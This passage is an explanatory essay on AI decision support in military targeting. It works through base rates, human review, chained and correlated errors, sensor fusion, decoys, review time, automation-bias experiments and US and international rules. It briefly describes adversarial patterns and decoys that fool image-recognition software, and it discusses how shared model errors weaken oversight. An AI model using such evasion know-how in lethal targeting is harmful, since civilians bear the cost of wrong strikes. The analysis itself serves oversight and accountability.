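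The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the program runs, there is one genuine target for every 49 other people. The program flags 90 percent of genuine targets and 5 percent of other people, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a genuine target. This is its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by 18 gives 18 correct flags for every 49 wrong ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1 percent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right. At 2 percent it needs 49. The invented program would have to cut its wrong flags from 5 percent of other people to 1.8 percent for half its flags to be right, and to 0.2 percent for nine in ten to be right.

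If half the people in a group were genuine targets, about 95 percent of the same program's nominations would be correct. A detector can therefore work well on vehicles in an assembly area near the front and badly on city traffic. The base rate can also fall during a campaign. If the army kills or captures half of the 20,000 genuine targets and runs the program again on everyone else, correct nominations drop to 9,000 but wrong ones stay at 49,000. The positive predictive value falls to 16 percent, although the software has not changed.

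People tend to overlook base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example, a mammogram that detects 80 percent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it. Even doctors often mistake the 80 percent for the chance that a positive result is right.

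Collecting more data about each person can produce more false alerts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyses systems that flag anyone who matches enough items on a list. In its example, the list has 1,000 items, an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one, and 15 matches trigger an alert. An innocent person has almost no chance of matching 15 particular items, but matches five on average and any 15 count, so about 226 people in a city of a million would trigger an alert by coincidence. Doubling the list to 2,000 items without raising the threshold would increase that number to more than 80,000. Someone who lives beside a watched site, and so has twice the usual chance of each match, would face that higher risk even with the shorter list.

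Real programs usually weigh evidence instead of counting it, and engineers can raise the threshold, so these figures do not predict how any particular system performs. But a file with 15 suspicious details can look much more damning than it is. For example, about 30 percent of Christo's Facebook connections are in the enemy army, which could be true of many civilians in a country at war.

### Review as a filter

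A reviewer who examines the 67,000 nominations can raise the share that are correct. The size of the increase depends on how many wrong nominations the reviewer removes and how many correct ones the reviewer removes by mistake.

| | Correct | Wrong | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's nominations | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| After a cursory review (removes 20% of the wrong, keeps 99% of the right) | 17,820 | 39,200 | 31% |
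| After a careful review (removes 80% of the wrong, keeps 95% of the right) | 17,100 | 9,800 | 64% |
| After a second, independent careful review | 16,245 | 1,960 | 89% |

The cursory reviewer still rejects almost 10,000 people, about 15 percent of the list, and could sincerely report that the army checks the machine's work. The careful reviewer rejects 60 percent. A rejection rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many nominations were wrong. An army could estimate this by having a separate team thoroughly investigate a random sample.

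The careful review also loses 900 genuine targets, compared with 180 for the cursory one. A commander who is short of targets will notice that loss at once. The 29,400 extra people the careful reviewer spares are harder to notice, because an assessment that checks whether a bomb hit the right house may never establish who lived there.

### Stages in a row

A review stage can reject what it receives, but many other stages just use it, as the drone crew in the story used the address from a phone record. Adding a stage improves the result if that stage can reject errors, but if it only passes them on, it adds another place for something to go wrong.

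Suppose a strike depends on five such stages: a detection, a translation, the match between a phone and a person, a location and a time. If each is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of the time. For all five to be right together 95 percent of the time, each would have to be right 99 percent of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the general formula for reasoning by language models, in which the chance of at least one error in *n* independent steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error rate at each step. An agent that takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time would finish without an error in 61 percent of cases.

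Only some of the other 23 percent of cases in the five-stage example would be wrongful strikes. If a drone loses the truck, usually nobody fires at it. Some errors make the attacker miss a target, and others put the wrong person or building in its place. A single figure for the whole chain combines both kinds, so it can't show how often the wrong person or building is struck, which matters most to civilians.

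The accuracy of the whole chain is also hard to estimate, because small uncertainties about each stage multiply. If each of the five stages is known only to be right between 90 and 98 percent of the time, the whole chain could be right anywhere from 59 to 90 percent of the time. *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models (v2.8)* (2016) simulated longer chains and found that large errors in each of 20 estimated probabilities could put their product off by about 200 percent.

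The simple formula ignores what happens to an error after it occurs. In self-driving cars, a mistake by an early module passes immediately to the later ones and then fades, because each new image corrects or overrides it. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this as a jump followed by exponential decay, with one parameter for the size of the jump and another for the rate of decay. Errors about a launcher that a drone is filming should fade in the same way. An error about a building on an old target list may barely fade at all, as happened with the outdated record of the Minab school.

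Some errors also disable later checks. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests AI agents on long series of changes to the same software, found that inherited faults accounted for a growing share of failures in later stages, and that faulty code often kept later tests from running. Collateral damage estimation has a similar weakness because it assumes the target was identified correctly.

Final success rates can hide these differences. *ReCAPA* (2026) points out that two agents may complete the same share of tasks even if one recovers from early mistakes and the other keeps making more. It proposes measuring how much an error raises the chance of another a few steps later, and how quickly that added risk fades. A targeting staff could apply both measures to recorded exercises.

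### Checks that fail together

Three independent checks that each catch half of the errors would let through one error in eight, or 6,125 of the 49,000 wrong nominations. If all three checkers read the same outdated record, each may find it internally consistent, and all 49,000 could get through with the same three signatures.

Most real checks fall somewhere in between. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated:

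N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here *N* is the number of opinions and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no decisions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. One answer from each of thirty models was therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, and by the formula, adding more models would not raise that above 1.7.

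Larger models also make similar mistakes to one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three of them on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to roughly 1.9 to 2.5. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on a legal test, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote still produced a wrong answer on some of them.

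If the Pentagon uses several suppliers' models, as it plans to, one may therefore be a poor check on another. Studies disagree on how much the supplier matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer, while the study of small models could not distinguish models of the same family from others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

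None of these studies tested models on military targets, where the correlation could be lower or higher. Two models will probably share any errors in a file they both summarise, but they might disagree usefully if they read different reports.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

A claim that a targeting system is 90 percent accurate could refer to any of four numbers:

- **The share of genuine targets that it finds.** The invented program scores 90 percent here, yet most of the people it nominates are the wrong ones.
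- **The share of its nominations that are right.** Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate is a figure of this kind. To achieve it with 37,000 names from 2.3 million people, the software could wrongly flag only about one person in 600.
- **The share of all people or objects that it classifies correctly.** The invented program gets 949,000 out of 1,000,000 right, or 95 percent. A program that never flagged anyone would score 98 percent.
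- **The program's own confidence.** This is a number that the software attaches to its answer, and it may have little to do with how often the answer is right.

An experimental Air Force program showed how far a system's confidence can be from its accuracy. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One report. In a later PBS interview, Khlaaf described it as a model that the Air Force had thought was 90 percent accurate. Simpson's account describes a worse problem in one way, because an officer who saw 90 percent on the screen would have had no hint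 that conditions had changed.

Khlaaf also told Democracy Now! that systems with a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 percent are not really different from indiscriminate targeting. Her range resembles the published figures for Maven's detection. But a detector that misses 40 percent of tanks does not send 40 percent of strikes to the wrong place, because the share of wrong strikes depends on false alarms, the base rate of real targets and what reviewers do. Her argument about chaining does not depend on the comparison with indiscriminate targeting, and she is right that a poor detector leaves reviewers with many errors to catch.

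### Terrain, season and deception

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, calls these conditions a "confidence envelope" and notes that even a different camera can degrade performance. The problem is older than machine learning. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the American technology think tank SCSP, automatic target recognition improved slowly through the 1980s and 1990s but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Guillaud (2026), in *Comprendre les défaillances de la chaîne d'élimination automatisée*, quotes the interactive's explanation that shadows, sensor noise and viewing angle can make ordinary variation look like a threat.

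Suppose that in winter the hypothetical program catches only 60 percent of genuine targets and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It now nominates 12,000 people correctly and 98,000 wrongly, so its positive predictive value drops from 27 to 11 percent. Because total nominations rise from 67,000 to 110,000, a headquarters that judged the software by how many people it nominated would conclude that it had improved.

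The errors come in bunches, which a yearly average would hide. Snow affects every camera in a region on the same day, so the staff may receive hundreds of bad nominations in one week and hardly any the next month.

An enemy causes errors on purpose and, unlike the weather, can try different decoys and build more of whichever kind works. Suppose a region has 20 rocket launchers and the enemy adds 80 wooden copies that the software cannot tell apart from real ones. Even if the software recognises every real launcher and ignores every civilian truck, four out of five of the targets it nominates will be decoys. Wooden launchers in Ukraine drew Russian cruise missiles in this way.

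Researchers have also shown that specially designed patterns can make image-recognition software miss an object. RAND judged this threat smaller than academic work implies, because attackers need detailed knowledge of the software and often have no practical way to apply the pattern. It found that cheaper, ordinary methods of hiding often work better, so a force that depends on automatic detection is still vulnerable to them.

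### When more sensors help

The main reply to this argument is that armed forces do not rely on one program. RAND reports that combining data from different kinds of sensor reduces the risk from attempts to fool the software, and the arithmetic behind the idea is sound. Suppose the army pairs the invented program with an equally good one that uses a different sensor, and nominates only people whom both flag. If their errors are independent, the two programs jointly catch 81 percent of genuine targets, or 16,200, and wrongly flag 0.25 percent of everyone else, or 2,450. The positive predictive value rises from 27 to 87 percent, a gain that would be much harder to achieve by improving a single program.

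The benefit shrinks quickly if the errors overlap. If the second program also flags half of the people the first one wrongly flagged, 24,500 wrong nominations remain, and the positive predictive value is 40 percent. Fusion therefore works best when the sensors respond to different physical properties. A wooden decoy launcher may look real on video but emit no engine heat or radio signals, so an infrared camera or a radio receiver has a good chance of exposing it. The enemy would then need to add a heater and a transmitter, which makes each decoy more expensive.

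More readings from the same sensor add much less. A drone that circles a truck for ten minutes may record 18,000 frames of video, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. Pollanen estimates that the effective number of readings is roughly the total divided by twice the number of readings over which they stay related. The 18,000 frames are therefore equivalent to about ten independent readings if they stay related for 900 frames, or 30 seconds.

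Several sensors can also detect an object correctly without any of them showing whether it is a military target. Radar, video and infrared may all report a truck, but none of them measures whether it belongs to the enemy. Fusing their data makes it more certain that there is a truck, but not that it is an enemy truck. The community centre story has the same uncertainty. Four people really are loading boxes, but the boxes could contain rockets or food.

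The order in which analysts see evidence also matters. In the story, a translated message raises the alarm and prompts the drone flight, so the analyst interprets the boxes with that message in mind. The video then seems to confirm the message, but someone who had seen only the video might not have thought of weapons. As with damage assessment, a second analyst could describe the scene before reading the file. Staff could also ask for a different type of source, such as a person who knows the building. The Israeli army reportedly did the reverse when it reduced the human intelligence required to back up a Lavender score, even though that evidence was among the least likely to share the software's mistakes.

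Software can also provide an independent check. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, suggests a program that watches the area around a target and warns the crew about people who have just arrived. It also suggests comparing the images behind the collateral damage estimate with the latest ones to find changes the crew may have missed. Both checks would act as filters using newer information than the original file, and a false alarm from either would usually delay a strike rather than cause a death.

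An armed force could measure how independent its checks are by inserting 100 files that it knows to be wrong and recording which ones each check catches. If two checks catch 50 each and work independently, about 25 files should get past both. If 45 get past, the second check is catching only 5 of the 50 files that the first one missed, and the staff would do better to give it a different source of information than to add a third check.

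## Where people still decide, and with how much time and information

A reviewer can reject a wrong file, planted or real, only with enough time to examine it and evidence that shows the mistake. The table shows the time and information available to the people who approved strikes in nine cases. "Checking time" means how long a person spent deciding whether a target was correct, not how long the target took to pass through the system.

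| Case | What the software does | Who approves | What that person sees | Reported checking time | Who can still stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White convoy strikes, 1969–72 | Sorts sensor signals, predicts where trucks will be | Two control-room officers | Sensor readings and a marker on a map | None | The same officers |
| Assault Breaker, 1982 (trials) | Guides the missile; submunitions pick out tanks | Ground-station staff | A radar picture of a column | None | Nobody, once the submunitions are loose |
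| AFATDS, 1995 (scenario) | Ranks the target, picks a weapon, checks airspace | A corps operator and an airspace officer | The target report and an airspace warning | None | Either of them |
| FIRESTORM, 2020 (exercise) | Picks a weapon and sends it the task | One person for each pairing | A recommended weapon | None | The same person |
| The Gospel, 2023 | Suggests buildings | An intelligence officer and a commander, according to the IDF | An analyst's file | None | Either of them |
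| Lavender and Where's Daddy?, 2023 | Scores people, reports when they come home | An intelligence officer; the IDF adds a commander | Little beyond a name and a man's voice, according to officers; a full analysis, according to the IDF | 20 seconds, from one officer | The approving officer, or whoever estimates civilian harm |
| Maven Smart System | Detects objects, ranks weapons, sends orders | A commander | A map with images, nearby civilians and ranked options | None | The commander, and the pilot if there is one |
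| Planned strikes on Iran, 2026 | Suggests and ranks targets, supplies coordinates | Usually a three-star commander, after legal review | A target file, which at Minab had an outdated label | None | The commander, until launch |
| Agent Network, 2026 | Searches reports and sensors, drafts options | A commander | A few options that the agents chose | None | The commander |

In most rows, the person who could stop the strike is the one who has already approved it. The airspace officer in the AFATDS scenario and the pilot who receives a target from Maven had no part in approving the strike. But the officer checks only for conflicts with friendly aircraft, and a pilot far from the target may see little more than coordinates.

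The only figure for checking time comes from one officer's recollection, and researchers dispute it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation that found the army formally required some human intelligence behind each name. That requirement does not refute the officer's description of his own routine. The two explanations are also compatible, because a commander who accepts a lower standard of proof makes shorter checks possible.

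Reviewers can be short of time without being short of information, and vice versa. Another ten minutes at the screen would have told the officers at Nakhon Phanom little, because nearly all their information came from a string of sensors. The people who reviewed the Minab file had far longer, but several of them probably read the same wrong record. Extra time helps when reviewers can use it to check a different source. The officers who used Lavender could have done this, because the army already had a procedure for cross-checking the evidence against each suspect, though it had stopped using it for junior ones.

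### Eighty-six seconds per target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That average would equal the time spent on each target only if one person had checked them all in a row, without sleep, starting when the strikes began.

Several people check targets at the same time, and planners had built many of the target files months or years earlier. If ten officers had reviewed 1,000 files for ten hours a day in the two weeks before the attack, they would have spent 1,400 hours, or 84 minutes per file, and the strikes would still have come 86 seconds apart.

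The commander at the end of the process has much less time. If one general had to approve all 1,000 targets and could spare two hours a day over the same two weeks, each target would get about 100 seconds. Adding reviewers would allow longer checks beforehand, but the general would still have about 100 seconds per target unless other officers could also approve them. Doctrine also lets a commander approve a whole list at once, so a general may never look at some targets individually.

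The later days of the campaign may have been harder for the staff, even though the pace was lower, at about 325 targets a day, or one every four and a half minutes. Some of these targets turned up during the war, so analysts had less time to build files on them. The staff may therefore have spent less time checking each target despite the longer interval between strikes.

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give a staff of 20 an average of 72 seconds per decision, though the time could vary widely. If 800 of the decisions are dismissals that take 15 seconds each, the other 200 can take five minutes each. If two people must look at every case, each person has an average of 36 seconds per case.

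Landes adds to the confusion in *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* by carelessly writing that Maven identified more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, when the Pentagon's figure was for targets struck. A count of identified targets doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them, since a program could identify 1,000 vehicles in a minute.

To measure review time, a headquarters would have to log when each person opened a file, which images and reports they looked at, and what they decided. The logs could still overstate their attention, since a file can stay open while its reader answers the phone.

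### How readily people accept wrong advice

Reviewers must also be willing to disagree with the machine. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, tested this willingness in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain, but drawn from city dwellers in China and Russia.

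Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned each time whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered advice, and they could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described this adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

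People changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser was well tested. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew most were better at judging when to follow it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The figure for the comparison group was 9.0 percent. The researchers also estimated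 the chance of following the advice when it was wrong, adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. It was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was supposedly well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. The researchers suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

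The comparison has weaknesses. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, which is close to guessing with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment for practice scores may not have removed this difference completely. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

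Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so if they rejected its correct advice 229 times, they did so almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes many trials in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The researchers write that they counted only cases where the advice contradicted the first answer, but 516 is roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

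The low rate of accepted errors may also be hard to reproduce at a real headquarters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with a program that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People using a targeting program that has been right 95 times in a row get little practice at catching its mistakes. The experiment tested only whether people followed a bad recommendation. It could not test whether they miss a danger because the software gives no warning. Some staff at Central Command may have made that mistake when they expected Maven to flag old records.

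Fast approvals can come from orders as well as from automation bias. As Kahn and colleagues point out, an officer who accepts a program's output because the army's procedures say to is obeying an instruction. The Israeli officers described such an instruction when they said the army had authorised wholesale use of Lavender's lists. Training officers to be sceptical would help little here, because their superiors had decided to trust the software.

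The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the case shows how hard it can be to classify these errors afterwards. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of too little trust in a machine, saying that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Crootof cites it as a case of too much trust, in the on-screen icon that marked the aircraft as a fighter. They may disagree because they treat the system's output as a single answer, when the crew could have trusted one part of it and ignored another.

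### What the American rules cover

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and, judging by the public debate in mid-2026, last revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive is more specific about the weapons themselves, which must work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow someone to terminate an attack, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a flow chart for working out which weapons need approval from senior officials. The Pentagon said little when reporters asked how these reviews were going, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

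The directive covers weapons more clearly than decision-support systems because its definition depends on what happens after someone activates the weapon. The same program for recognising launchers would normally need senior review if it steered a drone that attacked them without further orders, but not if it ranked them for an officer, even if the rankings influenced far more strikes than the drone carried out.

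Targeting doctrine still applies to each of those thousand strikes. Under it, staff are to validate the target, but it sets no limit on how often the program may be wrong. At Minab the missile went where people had sent it, so stricter rules on weapon autonomy would not have addressed the error in the target file.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected that the short timetable raised the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also asked how a new version would guard against mistakes in targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which is a gap in the 2023 text. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, thought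 the deadline was tight, while Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum as a whole.

Congress has considered putting some of these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require that people can supervise, interrupt and manually control the systems it covers. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Liang reported that the House committee's version was less specific, and that it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

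The proposed records would make accidents much easier to investigate, but a record of why the software chose a target does not show how long a person looked at the target. The draft also falls short of describing what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress set a minimum time for decisions on autonomous lethal attacks. If the minimum were five minutes and applied to every strike, one officer working without a break could approve at most 288 targets in a day, and 1,000 strikes in a day would need at least four officers working around the clock. The rule would be simple to audit, but it would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, which may have only seconds to respond. It would also do little good if the file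 the officer reads is wrong.

### The UN talks and the REAIM summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group leading the talks works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a text that most support. Under the group's provisional text of May 2025, states should take measures against automation bias. But the talks are about weapons, so they have much the same limit as the American directive.

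The talks had produced no treaty by 25 August 2026, when the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their 2023 joint appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines targeting people autonomously, Fortune (2026) reported. According to PBS (2026), the appeal did not ask for a blanket ban, and the two organisations had not confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle. A convoy strike that an officer approves from a ranked list would not cross this line, however quick the approval.

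The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, cover decision-support software as well as weapons, but their declarations are not binding. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China, which had supported the first summit's call to action, did not endorse the declaration.

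The United States had also promoted a separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. This fits an officer using Maven much better than the directive's weapon definitions do, but endorsing the declaration does not oblige a government to train anyone.

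### Is approving each strike enough?

Military officials generally say that a person makes the final decision, as Admiral Cooper did during the war with Iran. This is valuable because the commander can refuse, ask for another photograph or call a lawyer, and it is clear afterwards who decided. Landes reports that the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, wants consequential operations to keep "a human face and a human name" at the end of the chain. The center would allow defensive systems to act within tight limits set in advance, but require explicit human approval for offensive strikes.

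Crootof doubts that putting a person in the loop solves much, because people and machines working together fail in their own ways. She cites the 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. Sailors were at the controls, but the controls were confusing and led to the collision. By the same reasoning, a commander's signature improves a strike only if the earlier steps produce a file that someone could reasonably sign or reject.

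Crootof also questions how much accountability the signature provides. Criminal law usually requires a wilful act, so a commander who approved a mistaken strike in good faith will probably face no charge, and international law gives victims of accidents no general right to compensation. She proposes a separate system to compensate civilians for such accidents, which would give armed forces a financial reason to fix the process without anyone having to prove that the commander meant harm.

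Others argue that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they write the rules and define the classes of target. This argument is most persuasive for missile defence. A ship's captain cannot study each incoming missile, but can decide beforehand that for the next two hours the ship will shoot down anything that approaches within a certain area at several times the speed of sound. The captain has time to check flight schedules and warn aircraft away. Few civilian objects resemble this narrow class of target, and the permission soon expires.

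"Members of an armed group" are harder to define in this way, because no sensor measures membership. When the Israeli army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, it was also judging a class in advance from a sample. But the class depended on a score, the threshold changed, and people's phones passed to others after the sample was drawn.

If a commander spends ten hours writing a rule that then governs 500 strikes, that comes to 72 seconds of thought per strike, the same as the Army's goal gives its staff, but none of it goes to any individual target. This is a good use of the time if the targets are alike in every way that matters, as missiles in flight might be. But if one target is a house that a family moved into yesterday, a rule written last week won't reflect that, and somebody has to look again.

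The third position is that approval at machine speed is approval in name only. Davidovic argues a version of this for language-model agents, because the agent has already interpreted the evidence by the time the commander decides. The broadest version is the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which the digital-rights group Access Now published with Amnesty International and others on 15 June 2026. News reports described the signatories as 200 groups, but the statement lists 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including employees of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

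The statement calls on states to stop using AI in military targeting and to disclose how they use it in current conflicts. It calls on companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for kill chains, including programs that generate targets, and to withhold AI for other military decisions until "genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight, and transparency" are possible. This goes much further than the UN and Red Cross appeal because it covers software that only advises.

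Access Now and the other signatories argue that neither a human in the loop nor built-in restrictions can fix the problem at present. They say that a fast routine reduces review to automatic approval, that the software's apparent objectivity discourages doubt, and that its opacity makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. They also argue that even a program that identified militants without error would be dangerous, because it would change how armies fight by letting them attack far more people in their homes.

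The statement is weakest where it infers a lack of control from speed. It acknowledges that much is unclear about what AI did in the strikes on Iran, and a high number of strikes does not show how long anyone reviewed them. The cadets in the experiment rejected most of the wrong advice within seconds, though they had a guide that showed the right answer. A halt would also stop a program that searches target files for schools. It might not slow a campaign either, since the air staff in 2003 put more than 800 aim points a day on its planned lists without AI.

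Its demand for transparency is easier to defend, even for people who think current review is adequate. The Pentagon and the Israeli military could publish totals for review times and rejections without naming any targets.
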